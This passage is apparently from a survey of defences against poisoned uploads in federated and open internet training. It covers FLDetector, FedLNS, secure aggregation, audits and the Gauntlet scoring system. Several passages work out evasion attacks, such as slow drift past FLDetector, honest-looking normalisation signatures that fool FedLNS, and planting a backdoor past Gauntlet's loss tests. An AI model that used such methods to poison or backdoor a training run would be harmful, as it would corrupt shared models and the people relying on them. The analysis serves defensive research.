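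Results varied widely by dataset. Under the Trim attack, accuracy with the trimmed mean fell by less than 1 per cent on MNIST and by as much as 50 per cent on CIFAR-10. A defence may therefore do well on MNIST because the digits are easy to learn. FedRecover almost fully repaired poisoned models on MNIST and the fashion photographs, but fell 11 points short on FEMNIST and 19 on CIFAR-10.

Even tests that use non-IID data can be too easy for a defence. One popular method sorts participants into groups and gives each group more of one class, so each honest participant has nearly the same data as others in its group. The alternative draws a separate mix of classes for each participant from a Dirichlet distribution, which makes honest uploads vary more and malicious ones harder to detect. With the most uneven version of each split, the trimmed mean kept 75 per cent accuracy on the fashion photographs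 under the first method and 59 per cent under the second. A stronger attack, which searches in every round for the largest change the rule will accept, reduced the second figure to 51 per cent.

FLTrust came first against general damage in tests by Zhang and colleagues, who used the harder split. This eases a doubt about the original results, because FLTrust's designers used the easier split, according to the survey.

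Slow training makes a defence look worse because it gives attackers more rounds to do harm. FedRecover's designers trained on MNIST with single gradients for 2,000 rounds, and an attack lowered accuracy from 96 to 81 per cent. Khan and colleagues used local training and reached 98 per cent in 50 rounds, and the same attack lowered accuracy only to 96 per cent.

The two studies seem to conflict on simple attacks. Khan and colleagues regard random noise and reversed signs as too weak for a serious test, yet these were among the most damaging attacks in the benchmark. They ranked so high partly because the benchmark averages over many defences, including some that barely restrain a large random upload. Crude attacks expose such defences, but they are much less informative about a method designed to filter outliers, which needs testing against an attacker who knows how the filter works.

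### How a new test changes the verdict on FLDetector

FLDetector predicts each upload from the sender's previous one and flags participants whose uploads keep differing from the predictions. Khan and colleagues first tested it on three image collections, made slightly harder by small changes to the images or labels. On MNIST and a set of fashion photographs, it caught every attacker and flagged no honest participant. It flagged nobody on FEMNIST, where each participant holds one person's handwriting.

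They attribute the failure to the variety of handwriting, which spreads honest uploads further apart and makes malicious ones harder to distinguish. This is plausible, but their survey shows that FLDetector's designers had also used FEMNIST, so the added changes may have contributed to the failure.

They then designed an attack on the method. A malicious participant calculates the coordinator's prediction and adds a small change, about as large as the usual gap between predictions and real uploads. In the earlier example, the coordinator predicted (0.9, 0.6) and the honest hospital's upload was 0.05 away. An attacker in its place could send (0.86, 0.57), which is also 0.05 away and so looks just as consistent. The next prediction starts from that upload, so the attacker can move another 0.05 in the same direction. If the predictions are otherwise accurate, after 20 rounds the attacker could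 be one unit away from where it started without sending a suspicious upload.

These are the results with 20 per cent of participants malicious:

| Test | Honest participants flagged | Attackers missed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard attack | 0% | 0% |
| FEMNIST, standard attack | 0% | 100% |
| MNIST, new attack, local training | 1% | 100% |
| MNIST, new attack, single gradients | 45% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, new attack, single gradients | 35% | 33% |

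In the fourth row, FLDetector does worse than no defence. Of 100 participants, it would remove 36 of the 80 honest ones and keep all 20 attackers, raising the attackers' share from 20 to 31 per cent. Judged by the first row alone, FLDetector would have seemed a perfect detector.

A missed attacker may do little damage if its upload is close to the prediction. But detection errors can also undermine methods that rely on the detector. On FEMNIST, an attack lowered accuracy from 82 to 66 per cent. With 30 per cent of attackers missed and 30 per cent of honest participants wrongly removed, FedRecover brought accuracy back up to only 67 per cent.

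### The case that real systems are safer

In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues criticised laboratory tests for exaggerating the danger. Their study covers untargeted attacks on systems such as phone keyboards, where they estimated that 0.1 per cent of participants or fewer would realistically be compromised. On CIFAR-10 with plain averaging, poisoned data from 0.1 per cent of participants reduced accuracy from 86.6 to 85.1 per cent, and altered uploads from 0.01 per cent reduced it to 82.9 per cent. On a set of shopping records, the poisoned data reduced accuracy from 85.4 to 85.3 per cent, and the altered uploads reduced it to 76.4 per cent.

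The study calls plain averaging "highly robust", which seems generous when one compromised device in 10,000 can lower accuracy by nine points. Its evidence for simple defences is stronger. With 1 per cent of participants malicious, robust rules lost less than 1 per cent accuracy in most settings, and a limit on upload length protected the model as well as rules that need much more computation. Limiting how many training examples each participant contributes was also highly effective against poisoned data. In groups of up to 100 organizations, poisoned data did no harm even under plain averaging.

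Later work largely supports the earlier study's findings on general damage in very large groups. Khan and colleagues trained a language model on posts by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with 50 users active per round. The attack did serious damage under plain averaging when 20 per cent of users were malicious, but had no effect below 2 per cent. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr worked on both studies, so this isn't fully independent confirmation.

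Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, extended the argument to backdoors, with tests on images, text and tabular data. They simulated 100 participants, only 1 to 10 per cent of them malicious, and the coordinator picked ten at random each round. Some participants had slow devices or lost their connection, and attackers couldn't see honest uploads. Several attacks that had looked reliable in idealized tests became erratic, stopped working or visibly lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs. The coordinator used plain averaging throughout, so these results don't show how well any screening method works.

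Part of Chen and colleagues' argument overstates how rare attacks would be. They calculate that a participant with a 10 per cent chance of selection in each round has a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking part in five given rounds in a row. That is correct for one participant, but if ten of the 100 participants are malicious, the coordinator picks at least one of them in 67 per cent of rounds, and in five rounds in a row about 13 per cent of the time.

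They also compared 14 federated learning platforms and found that 11 offer no explicit protection against poisoning. They attribute the slow adoption of published defences to their complexity and the extra computing and infrastructure they need. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that simple averaging is usually good enough for phones, which, if true, also helps explain the slow adoption.

### Why both findings can be true

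The studies assume different proportions of malicious participants. With 50 participants per round, the coordinator receives about ten malicious uploads each round if 20 per cent of participants are malicious, but only about one every 20 rounds if 0.1 per cent are.

A single malicious participant makes up a larger share of a small group. In a group of 20, that share is 5 per cent, or 50 times the ceiling for phones. Whether this is a realistic danger depends on how the group chose its members. The laboratory figures are the better guide for open groups, whose members are not bound by contracts as hospitals and banks are.

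How well a defence works also depends on the attacker's aim. In the benchmark, limiting upload length raised MNIST accuracy under general attacks from 62.4 to 77.9 per cent, but it only reduced the success rate of targeted attacks from 76.7 to 75.6 per cent. The 2021 finding that simple defences are enough may therefore not hold for backdoors, which that study didn't test.

### What a fair test should report

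A test of a screening method should report the rates of false alarms and misses separately for every round, and the share of participants who were malicious. The 2023 firewall came without these rates. Reporting them by round matters because a detector may improve or fail as training continues, and a result from the last round can be luck. Chen and colleagues propose averaging an attack's success over the last 10 per cent of rounds and reporting how much it varies. Over 200 rounds, this would distinguish a backdoor that works steadily from one that happened to work in round 200.

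The test should also include a run without attackers, since a defence can reduce accuracy even when there is no attack. When Shejwalkar and colleagues compared aggregation rules on non-IID CIFAR-10 data with 1,000 participants, plain averaging reached 86.6 per cent accuracy and Krum 46.9. The median reached 84.2, a loss of 2.4 points, but it lost almost 20 in the EnCAgg tests. One comparison is therefore not enough to establish how much accuracy a rule loses.

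Model accuracy is not a reliable measure of how well a defence stops targeted attacks. In the benchmark's targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, FLTrust kept higher accuracy than Multi-Krum (71.3 per cent versus 68.0), but the attacks succeeded 46.3 per cent of the time against FLTrust and 8.6 per cent against Multi-Krum.

Results for participants with rare data should be reported separately, because overall accuracy can hide how much an attack harms them. Khan and colleagues trained on a version of CIFAR-10 in which one class had ten times as many images as each of the others. With the trimmed mean as the defence, an attack reduced overall accuracy from 68 to 48 per cent. Accuracy on the common class was still 64 per cent, but average accuracy on the other nine fell from about 48 to about 23 per cent. A hospital whose patients mostly belonged to the less common classes would have a nearly useless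 model. On FEMNIST, most participants had accuracy below the overall figure after an attack.

Finally, testers should report how much computing time, storage and extra uploads the method needs, and compare it with the simplest alternative given the same resources. In one of the re-tests, FedRecover restored a poisoned model to about 76 per cent accuracy. Retraining from scratch with only the honest participants and the same number of uploads gave about 80 per cent.

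## What does screening cost in computation and privacy?

The amount of computation a check needs depends mainly on the number of participants and the number of parameters. The coordinator reads each upload once to measure its length, but it has to compare every pair of uploads to compute the distances that Krum needs. With 100 participants, that means 4,950 comparisons instead of 100 length checks, or about 50 times the work, and with 1,000 participants it is about 500 times the work.

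The table gives rough operation counts per round for 100 participants and a language model with a billion parameters. It assumes the coordinator tests each upload on 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and each participant trains on a million tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, running a model takes two operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes six.

| Check | Cost grows with | Operations per round |
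|---|---|---|
| Shape of the upload | n | A few hundred |
| Length | nd | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| Coordinate-wise median | nd log n | 7 × 10¹¹ |
| Pairwise distances | n²d | 10¹³ |
| Test run on every upload | nd × test tokens | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Full recomputation | nd × training tokens | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Spectral filter, computed naively | nd² or more | 10²⁰ or more |

Computing all 4,950 pairwise distances between 100 uploads takes more computation than checking their lengths, but less than a five-hundredth of what one participant uses for training. Memory may be the bigger problem, because 100 uploads of a billion values take up 400 GB at four bytes per value. The coordinator can reduce the memory needed by processing the parameters in blocks and adding up the squared distances from each block, which gives the same result.

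Test runs take about 200 times as much computation as calculating pairwise distances. This makes shortcuts appealing, such as the firewall's one-branch check and the two-stage evaluation in live runs.

### What a spectral filter buys

Like DnC, a spectral filter removes the uploads that lie furthest out along the direction of greatest variation, or gives them less weight. It repeats this until no direction looks suspicious, then averages the remaining uploads.

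In return for the extra work, the coordinator gets a much stronger guarantee. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, express it as

‖result − honest average‖ ≤ β√V

where V is the variance of the honest uploads in the direction where they vary most. For the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median, β grows in proportion to √d, which is about 31,600 for a billion parameters. For a spectral filter, β doesn't depend on d, apart from logarithmic factors. The large bound for the simpler rules isn't just a weakness of the proofs. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, point out that in the worst case their error really does grow with √d.

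In the earlier example, ten of 100 participants add 0.5 to each of a million noisy values. Honest noise alone produces a variance of up to about 10,200 in any direction. The variance along the attackers' shared direction is about 32,500, so the filter selects that direction. The attackers' uploads fall about 540 units to one side of the average, and the honest uploads fall about 60 units to the other. The filter can therefore remove all ten attackers, although their uploads are only 12 per cent longer than honest ones.

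The naive method takes a lot of computation because it writes out the covariance matrix, which records how every pair of parameters varies together and has 10¹⁸ entries for a billion parameters. RandEigen, a method from Lee and colleagues, avoids this by estimating the main direction with a fast randomised procedure, so the computation grows roughly in proportion to nd. It also stops when the variance stabilises, so the coordinator doesn't have to know in advance how much honest uploads vary. RandEigen was about 15 times as fast as the earlier filter with 1,000 dimensions and more than 300 times as fast with over 8,000.

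Lee and colleagues call RandEigen the first method to combine this speed with such a strong guarantee, but Zhu and colleagues had already noted that other techniques could make filters about as fast as the median. For a small group, such as 100 uploads, a server can also compute the main direction exactly using the 100 × 100 table of their dot products, which takes about as much computation as the pairwise distances. Computation is therefore a weak reason to avoid spectral filters for groups of this size.

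Some implementations instead divide each upload into chunks of, say, 1,000 parameters and filter each chunk separately. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (2023) explains that an attacker can then bias every chunk, which removes the filter's main advantage. Suppose the ten attackers add only 0.15 to each value. Over the whole upload, the variance in their direction is about 12,000, above the 10,200 that noise can produce. In a chunk of 1,000 values, it is about 12, but noise alone can produce up to 17, so the attackers pass the filter in every chunk and move the whole average by 15 units per round. In a model with a billion parameters, a bias of length b in each of the million chunks adds up to a total bias of length 1,000b.

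Filtering the whole upload also has limits. The proof for RandEigen requires fewer than one participant in 12 to be malicious, and its guarantee is weaker when honest participants' data differ, because V is then larger. Lee and colleagues found that RandEigen still worked when 20 per cent of participants were malicious, and that it lowered accuracy by at most 2 per cent when there was no attack. They acknowledge that an attack might succeed without moving the average much in any round, which is the main worry with backdoors.

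### Screening a small part of each upload

The coordinator can also save work by examining only some of the parameters. *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models, using the normalisation layers. These layers keep the signals inside the network at a steady scale, and their few trainable parameters stretch or shift those signals. A typical model with seven billion parameters has about 266,000 parameters in these layers, or 0.004 per cent of the total.

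FedLNS works in four steps:

1. The coordinator subtracts the current normalisation parameters from those in each returned model. The difference is the participant's signature.
2. It stores the latest signature from every participant it has seen. For each parameter, it computes the median of the stored values and their typical distance from that median.
3. It expresses each new signature in units of that typical distance. The median size of the resulting values is the participant's deviation score.
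4. It checks whether one or two bell-shaped groups describe the round's signatures better. If one group is enough, it keeps everybody. If there are two, it keeps the group with the lower deviation scores and averages the full uploads of its members.

Unlike k-means, the last step of FedLNS doesn't force a split, but results were nearly the same when Li and colleagues forced the method to form two groups. The signatures it stores from earlier rounds may matter more. With 40 per cent of participants malicious and 20 chosen per round, attackers outnumber honest participants in more than one round in ten. A method that compares only that round's uploads can then treat the attackers as honest, while FedLNS still has the earlier signatures for comparison.

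The tests of FedLNS used 200 participants and three small language models trained from scratch. Malicious participants put a random word in place of every word the model was supposed to predict. The table gives perplexity for a GPT-style model trained on Wikipedia text with IID data. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Malicious participants | FedLNS | Multi-Krum | FLAME | Plain average | Median |
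|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,247 | 1,242 | 1,324 | 1,243 | 1,485 |
| 20% | 1,249 | 1,320 | 1,345 | 1,374 | 1,453 |
| 40% | 1,282 | 1,450 | 1,524 | 1,591 | 1,751 |

FedLNS lost almost no performance without an attack and only 3 per cent with 40 per cent of participants malicious. It also beat all six alternatives at 40 per cent on the other two models, and on non-IID data. But these models are very weak. A perplexity of 1,250 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1,250 equally likely tokens. It's unclear whether signatures separate malicious participants from honest ones as well when a model is already good and honest updates are small.

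The method also delays the first model update until the coordinator has signatures from half the participants, which takes about seven rounds when 20 of 200 take part in each.

The main assumption is that harmful training leaves a trace in the normalisation layers. Li and colleagues support it with a formula for how an upload changes the model's preference for one token over another:

change in preference ≈ gₚ · Δp + g_q · Δq

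Here Δp is the change in the normalisation parameters, Δq is the change in all the others, and gₚ and g_q measure how strongly each affects the preference. The formula shows that normalisation parameters influence the output, but a harmful upload need not change them unusually, because an attacker can do all the damage through Δq.

An attacker who knows the method could train honestly, keep the resulting normalisation parameters and edit the other 99.996 per cent. Its signature would then be identical to an honest participant's. Li and colleagues exclude attackers who imitate honest signatures from their threat model, along with Sybil identities and participants who reset their accounts. FedLNS is a promising filter for corrupted training data and needs little computation, but it offers little protection against altered uploads unless the coordinator also checks the rest of the upload.

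### Why privacy gets in the way

All of these checks require the coordinator to read individual uploads, which is a privacy risk because a coordinator can sometimes reconstruct training images from a gradient. The form of secure aggregation that Bonawitz and colleagues introduced in 2017 prevents the coordinator from reading individual uploads by masking each one with random numbers that cancel when the uploads are added together.

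Suppose participants A, B and C want to upload the numbers 5, 4 and 1. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one adds and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 10 for A and B, 20 for A and C, and 30 for B and C, the participants send:

- A: 5 + 10 + 20 = 35
- B: 4 − 10 + 30 = 24
- C: 1 − 20 − 30 = −49

The sum is 10, as it should be, but the coordinator can learn nothing from the individual numbers. If C had uploaded 1,000 instead of 1, the coordinator would see 950 and couldn't tell whether the attack or the random numbers had made the value so large.

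For real uploads, each pair of participants needs a random number for every parameter. With 100 participants and a billion parameters, each participant generates about 99 billion random numbers. Participants usually derive these from short shared keys, so they don't have to send the numbers themselves. However, they need extra messages to remove the random numbers of anyone who drops out.

Bucketing partly protects privacy because the coordinator needs only the average of each bucket. Zhu and colleagues note that their robust protocols can be combined with secure aggregation.

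### Proving that a hidden upload is within bounds

Participants can also prove that their hidden uploads meet a condition. In RoFL, a system from 2021, each participant attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the upload stays within a size limit and reveals nothing else about it. The coordinator learns whether each participant passed and the sum of the uploads.

Enforcing a length limit cryptographically stops an attacker from overwhelming the sum, but short uploads that point the wrong way still pass, as they do with any length limit. The limit is also harder to choose because the coordinator can't see the uploads and so can't use their median length. The cryptography has to cover every parameter, so it takes far more computation than measuring a length directly.

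EIFFeL (Roy Chowdhury et al., 2022) supports more general tests. Participants split their uploads with Shamir's secret sharing, which hides a number in a random polynomial. To let any two people together recover the number 5, a participant might choose f(x) = 5 + 3x and hand out f(1) = 8, f(2) = 11 and f(3) = 14. Any two of these values determine the line and therefore f(0) = 5, but one value alone reveals nothing about the 5. The participants use their shares to jointly check one another's uploads, and the coordinator adds up only those that pass.

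A test under EIFFeL can be stricter than a size limit, for example by comparing an upload's direction with a public reference, but it still misses whatever the same test would miss if the uploads were visible. Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *SMTFL*, criticise EIFFeL for requiring heavy computation and communication and for tolerating only a limited number of malicious participants. If a participant had to send each of 99 others a share as long as its upload, a 4 GB upload would become almost 400 GB. Such an increase may be acceptable for a small image classifier, but hardly for a large language model over home connections.

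### Scoring groups of three

Zhao and colleagues avoid most of this cryptography by having the coordinator judge groups of three participants. In each round, participant A splits its gradient into two random parts, and each group member adds a number that only it and the coordinator know.

With the same uploads of 5, 4 and 1, A might split its 5 into 2 and 3, and the added numbers might be 10, 20 and 30. A sends 2 to C and 3 + 10 = 13 to B. B adds its own 4 and 20 and passes 37 to C. C adds the 2 from A, its own 1 and 30, and uploads 70. The coordinator subtracts the added numbers, which total 60, and gets the group's sum, 10. It can learn one member's value only if both other members help.

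Zhao and colleagues argue that participants won't help because they would expose their own information. This is reasonable for honest participants, but an attacker who uploaded invented numbers has nothing to expose. If one party controls two accounts in the group and works with the coordinator, the third participant has no protection.

The coordinator tests how each group's sum affects the model. If performance drops by more than a threshold, all three members lose a point, and if it improves by more than the threshold, they appear to gain one. The printed rule subtracts a point in both cases, but the explanation after it contradicts this. The coordinator forms new groups each round and removes anyone whose total falls too low.

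Regrouping separates attackers from the honest participants who share their groups. If 25 per cent of participants are malicious, an honest participant has at least one attacker in its group 44 per cent of the time. Suppose every group with an attacker fails the test, and participants are removed after losing six points. An attacker is then removed after six rounds, but an honest participant has about a 0.7 per cent chance of being removed that quickly, because it would have to share a group with an attacker in every round. With a limit of four points, the chance is 3.7 per cent.

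The experiments show a similar pattern, with 150 participants, a quarter of them malicious. These are the shares of honest participants that the coordinator wrongly removed:

| Removal limit | Digits | Fashion photographs | Digits and letters | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 7.1% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 0.9% |
| 6 points | 0% | 3.5% | 4.4% | 0% |
| 8 points | 0.9% | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |

It found at least 95 per cent of attackers in all these tests, and all of them with a limit of six. This is strong evidence that group scores can identify individuals, but these attackers were easier to find because they misbehaved in every round. One that attacked only occasionally could regain points between attacks. The false-alarm rate also rose when participants had very uneven data.

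The accuracy results are harder to interpret. On CIFAR-10, the model reached 67.8 per cent without an attack but 73.9 per cent after the defence dealt with random uploads from a quarter of participants. A defence shouldn't make a poisoned run more accurate than a clean one, so the results probably vary a lot between runs.

Testing 50 groups instead of 150 individuals cuts the number of test runs by two-thirds. But Zhao and colleagues also store encrypted gradients so they can remove an attacker's contributions later. This takes 0.5 MB per participant for the digits and 256 MB per participant for CIFAR-10, where the total for all 150 is about 38 GB. Encrypting one participant's data takes less than a second in either case. Since the test measures performance, an attacker would lose no points for a backdoor that leaves accuracy unchanged.

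### Letting outsiders check the coordinator

Screening also gives the coordinator the power to exclude participants, and outsiders may want to know whether it followed its own rules. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving and Publicly Auditable Federated Learning* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a public record of each decision. The coordinator can still read each participant's gradients, so the scheme protects participants only from one another and from outsiders.

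As in FLTrust, the coordinator rejects uploads that point away from its own gradient. After training, it publishes disguised versions of the gradients on a blockchain, a public ledger that is hard to alter. The participant disguises a gradient by multiplying each value by +a or −a, with the signs chosen at random. The coordinator multiplies each value of its own gradient by +b or −b, using the same signs.

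Suppose the participant's gradient is (1.0, 0.7) and the coordinator's is (0.8, 0.6), with a = 3, b = 5 and signs (+, −). The published vectors are (3.0, −2.1) and (4.0, −3.0). Their dot product is 18.3, which is 15 times the true value of 1.22, so anyone can confirm that the true value is positive and that the coordinator was right to accept the upload. A second set of disguises, which cancel in the sum, lets outsiders check the average.

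The record seems to reveal information about the gradients, although Zeng and colleagues say it reveals nothing. The multiplier is the same for every value except for its sign, so anyone can see that the second value was 0.7 times the size of the first. Zeros also remain zeros, which in a language model could reveal which words a participant never used. The second disguise may also be flawed, because the coordinator appears to give each participant one set of random numbers before training and reuse it in every round. If so, subtracting one round's record from another's would reveal how the gradient had changed.

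In a test on handwritten digits with 20 participants, nine of whom used random labels, the scheme reached 97.0 per cent accuracy, against 91.0 for plain averaging. Each participant spent about 0.2 seconds per round preparing the signatures and disguised gradients, and sent an extra 1.1 MB. Over 500 rounds, the extra data from all 20 participants comes to about 11 GB for a small digit recogniser, so a public record for a large model would be enormous. The audit can confirm that the coordinator applied its rule correctly, but an attack that passes the direction test will also pass the audit.

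### Checking the work instead of the upload

A coordinator that has the training data can recompute uploads instead of judging their appearance, and random audits make this much cheaper than checking everyone. If the coordinator recomputes each upload with a probability of 5 per cent, the chance of catching a participant who cheats in 20 rounds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

After 60 harmful uploads, a participant has a 95 per cent chance of having been caught. Cheating less often lowers that chance, so a participant that cheats in only four of 20 rounds has a 19 per cent chance of being caught. But an exact audit raises almost no false alarms about what a participant computed, so one failed audit is much better grounds for a ban than one flag from a statistical test.

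*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) combines audits with centred clipping, which limits the damage attackers can do before the audits catch them. The system has no central coordinator. Each participant publishes a short fingerprint of its gradient so that it can't change the gradient later. The participants then choose who checks whom by jointly generating a random number that none of them can predict or control. A checker skips its own training for that step and recomputes another participant's gradient. If it reports a mismatch, all the participants repeat the calculation and ban the accused if the report is true, or the accuser if it is false.

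In tests on CIFAR-10 with 16 participants, seven of them malicious, the group recovered from every attack but one with a single checker per step. The exception, Little Is Enough, required two checkers, or an eighth of the group's computing power. The participants usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps, which is plausible because with one checker, each attacker at first faces an honest check about once every 27 steps. Without attacks, final accuracy was at most 0.6 per cent lower than in ordinary training. The method also worked for ALBERT-large, a language model. The extra communication doesn't grow with the size of the model.

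These are some of the best results against a near-majority of attackers, but they depend on every participant having access to all the training data. Gorbunov and colleagues also require newcomers to compute gradients honestly for a number of steps before their work counts, so an attacker needs computing power for each additional account.

Comparing fingerprints also requires results to match exactly. Computers round numbers, so adding the same values in a different order can change the last digits, and different graphics processors often use different orders. Proof-of-learning, proposed in 2021, tolerates small differences. A participant records the order of its data and saves copies of the model during training, and a checker repeats selected parts of the training. But an attacker can try to hide small changes within the tolerance.

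Verde, which the company Gensyn presented in 2025, instead fixes the order of operations so that different machines produce identical results. At least two providers do the same work. If their answers differ, a referee finds the first step where they diverged, then the first operation within that step, and recomputes only that operation. A binary search finds the step among 1,000 in about ten comparisons, so the referee needs little computing power. The total computation is still at least double that of the original training, and at least one provider must be honest.

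Recomputation can't detect poisoned data that a participant processed honestly. If a hospital trains on 4,000 scans with swapped labels, anyone who repeats the calculation on those scans will get the same upload. Audits do catch a participant who swaps labels in data the coordinator assigned, because the checker uses the original labels. But someone may have poisoned that data before training began. Lee and colleagues cite research suggesting that an attacker could realistically poison 1 to 5 per cent of a training set collected from the web. Honest participants who trained on the poisoned data would then upload harmful gradients that pass every audit.

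## How do open internet training runs screen uploads from strangers?

Open internet runs train on public text, so the coordinator can test uploads on the same kind of text participants train on. It can also give each participant a random portion of one large collection, so honest uploads differ from one another much less than uploads from hospitals with different patients.

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* introduced a screening system called Gauntlet in May 2025. Gauntlet runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in tokens. A coordinator called the validator scores the participants, and the scores determine how much each one earns and whose uploads enter the model. Because payment gives participants a reason to fake their work, Gauntlet has to catch freeloaders as well as saboteurs.

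### Quick checks on many participants

At the end of each round, participants have a short window to save their uploads to cloud storage that the validator can read. The validator checks that each upload arrived within that window and that its tensors (the blocks of numbers that make up the model) have the right dimensions and data type.

It also checks whether the participant is training the current version of the model. Every participant sends two parameter values from each tensor, N values in total, and the validator compares them with its own copy:

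SyncScore = (1/αN) Σᵢ |θᵢ(validator) − θᵢ(participant)|

Here α is the learning rate. Gauntlet keeps only the sign of each value in the combined update, so every round moves every parameter up or down by α. Dividing the difference by α therefore gives a rough count of missed updates, and the validator sets the limit at 3. Because updates in opposite directions cancel, a participant reaches 3 after three missed updates if each parameter moved in the same direction every time, but only after about 15 if the directions were random.

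The validator runs these checks every round on the participants whose uploads currently count. When a participant fails any of them, the validator multiplies that participant's running score μ by 0.75, so four failures in a row cut μ by about two-thirds. The checks find slow connections and software faults, but a competent attacker can upload on time and report the correct parameters.

### Measuring what an upload does to the model

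The main test takes much more computation, so the validator runs it on a few randomly chosen participants per round. As in Zeno, the score of an upload Δ is the amount by which it lowers the loss, here on a random sample D of training text and without a penalty for length:

LossScore(Δ, D) = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

The step size β is smaller than the learning rate because one participant's upload is noisier than the average of many, so a full step would more often raise the loss even if the participant were honest.

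Scores still vary from one round to the next, partly because of sampling error, so the validator ranks uploads only against others tested in the same round. It feeds these rankings into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, to calculate each participant's LossRating. A participant that keeps outranking others earns a high LossRating, even if the validator tests it only occasionally.

A useful upload doesn't prove that its sender did any work. Participants can read one another's uploads, so one could copy another's, or register twice and send the same upload from both accounts. The validator therefore assigns every participant its own portion of text each round, and tests the upload on that portion as well as on random text. An upload should help most with the text its sender trained on. The validator updates μ accordingly:

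μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) · sign(LossScore(Δ, assigned) − LossScore(Δ, random))

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, controls how slowly μ changes. A participant that trains on its assigned text usually gets +1, so its μ rises. A copier gets +1 and −1 about equally often, so its μ stays near zero.

Unlike exact recomputation, this test lets participants use extra text or better settings. It also seems to leave a loophole, because one party could train on the text assigned to several of its accounts and send nearly the same result from each, and every copy should pass.

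The participant's overall score is

PeerScore = μ · LossRating

The validator averages the uploads of the highest scorers with equal weight and ignores the rest. Each participant's pay is proportional to the square of their lead over the lowest scorer. If three participants score 10, 6 and 2, their leads are 8, 4 and 0, so the first two receive 80 and 20 per cent of the tokens and the third gets nothing. The developers chose the square so that someone with ten graphics processors would earn more by running one strong participant than ten weak ones, which discourages Sybil identities.

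### One participant over three rounds

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a participant starts with μ = 0.6 and a LossRating of 25, which gives a score of 15. It needs at least 14 for its uploads to count. It trains honestly in the first round, uploads too late in the second and copies somebody else's upload in the third:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick checks | Pass | Fail | Pass |
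| Fall in loss on assigned text | 0.005 | Not tested | 0.002 |
| Fall in loss on random text | 0.003 | Not tested | 0.003 |
| μ afterwards | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| LossRating afterwards | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Score | 16.6 | 12.5 | 8.6 |

In round 1, μ becomes 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.64, and a good rank raises the rating slightly. In round 2, the validator ignores the late upload and multiplies μ by 0.75, which takes the participant below 14. The copied upload in round 3 is as useful as the original, so the rating holds steady. But the copy helps less with the assigned text than with random text, so μ falls to 0.9 × 0.48 − 0.1 = 0.33.

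To get back above 14, the participant has to pass its next four assigned-text tests. If 20 participants are active and the validator tests five per round, that takes about 16 rounds.

When μ is negative, failing a quick check raises the score instead of lowering it, since multiplying −0.4 by 0.75, for example, gives −0.3. This probably matters little, because a participant with a negative score is unlikely to be among the highest scorers.

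### Harmful uploads that the scores let through

The developers acknowledge that the scoring may never detect a malicious participant, and that a participant with a good score can send a harmful upload before its score falls.

An attacker could exploit the first gap to plant a backdoor by training on its assigned text plus some poisoned text of its own. Its upload would lower the loss on random text, and lower it further on the assigned text, so the attacker would pass both tests and get paid. Gauntlet deliberately allows extra training text, so the validator couldn't reject the upload just for using it.

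The size of the second gap depends on how often the validator tests each participant. With 20 active participants and five tests per round, a trusted participant that turns malicious gets an average of three uploads into the model before its next loss test. A single malicious upload could take over a round if the sender made it large enough to outweigh all the other uploads in that round.

Gauntlet rescales every upload to length 1 before averaging, so an attacker can't outweigh the other participants by sending larger numbers. In the five-upload example, rescaling turns the malicious (−3, −3) into (−0.71, −0.71), and it would do the same to (−3,000,000, −3,000,000). The four honest uploads add up to (2.93, 2.69), which makes the total (2.23, 1.98). Gauntlet keeps only the signs, so both parameters move up by α, as they would without the attacker.

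However, the limit applies to the whole upload, so an attacker can concentrate its influence on a small share of the parameters. In a model with a million parameters, an honest upload of length 1 has values of about 0.001. If 14 honest participants all agree about a parameter, their values add up to about 0.014. An attacker who puts nearly all of its length into just under 5,000 parameters can give each one a value slightly above 0.014, which outweighs the 14 honest participants combined on those parameters.

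The loss test might miss this, because the validator also reduces an upload to its signs before testing it. The attacker could fill the other 99.5 per cent of the upload with tiny numbers of the correct sign, which would do as well in the test as an honest participant's values but barely affect the average. This calculation ignores Gauntlet's compression of uploads, which could make the attack harder. The developers did not test the attack.

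### The run with 1.2 billion parameters

The developers used Gauntlet to train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model over 20,000 rounds. The validator ran loss tests on five participants per round and averaged the uploads of the top 15. Participants received a basic script that processed about 400,000 tokens per round, but they could modify it. A single H100 (a data-centre graphics processor) could process more than that in a round.

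For comparison, the developers trained a similar model in a controlled setting, with 15 participants and a standard optimiser. The two models performed almost identically. Both scored 51.0 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short descriptions. On PIQA, which tests physical common sense, the open run's model scored 71.4 per cent and the controlled one scored 71.9.

But the open run may have used much more text, an estimated 100 to 200 billion tokens compared with 120 billion. Extra text could have made up for some damage, so equal scores don't show that the run was undamaged.

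The developers report that rescaling "significantly reduced the impact of byzantine peers" in practice. They don't say how many such peers they saw, what they did, or how many honest participants lost their place by mistake. Their detection test was a simulation with three participants. One trained normally, one processed twice as much text, and one paused for three rounds and then continued with an outdated model. The ratings quickly separated the three, even though individual loss scores varied widely. Gauntlet can therefore reward extra work and expose an outdated model, but the test didn't include a participant trying to do harm while looking honest.

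### Covenant-72B

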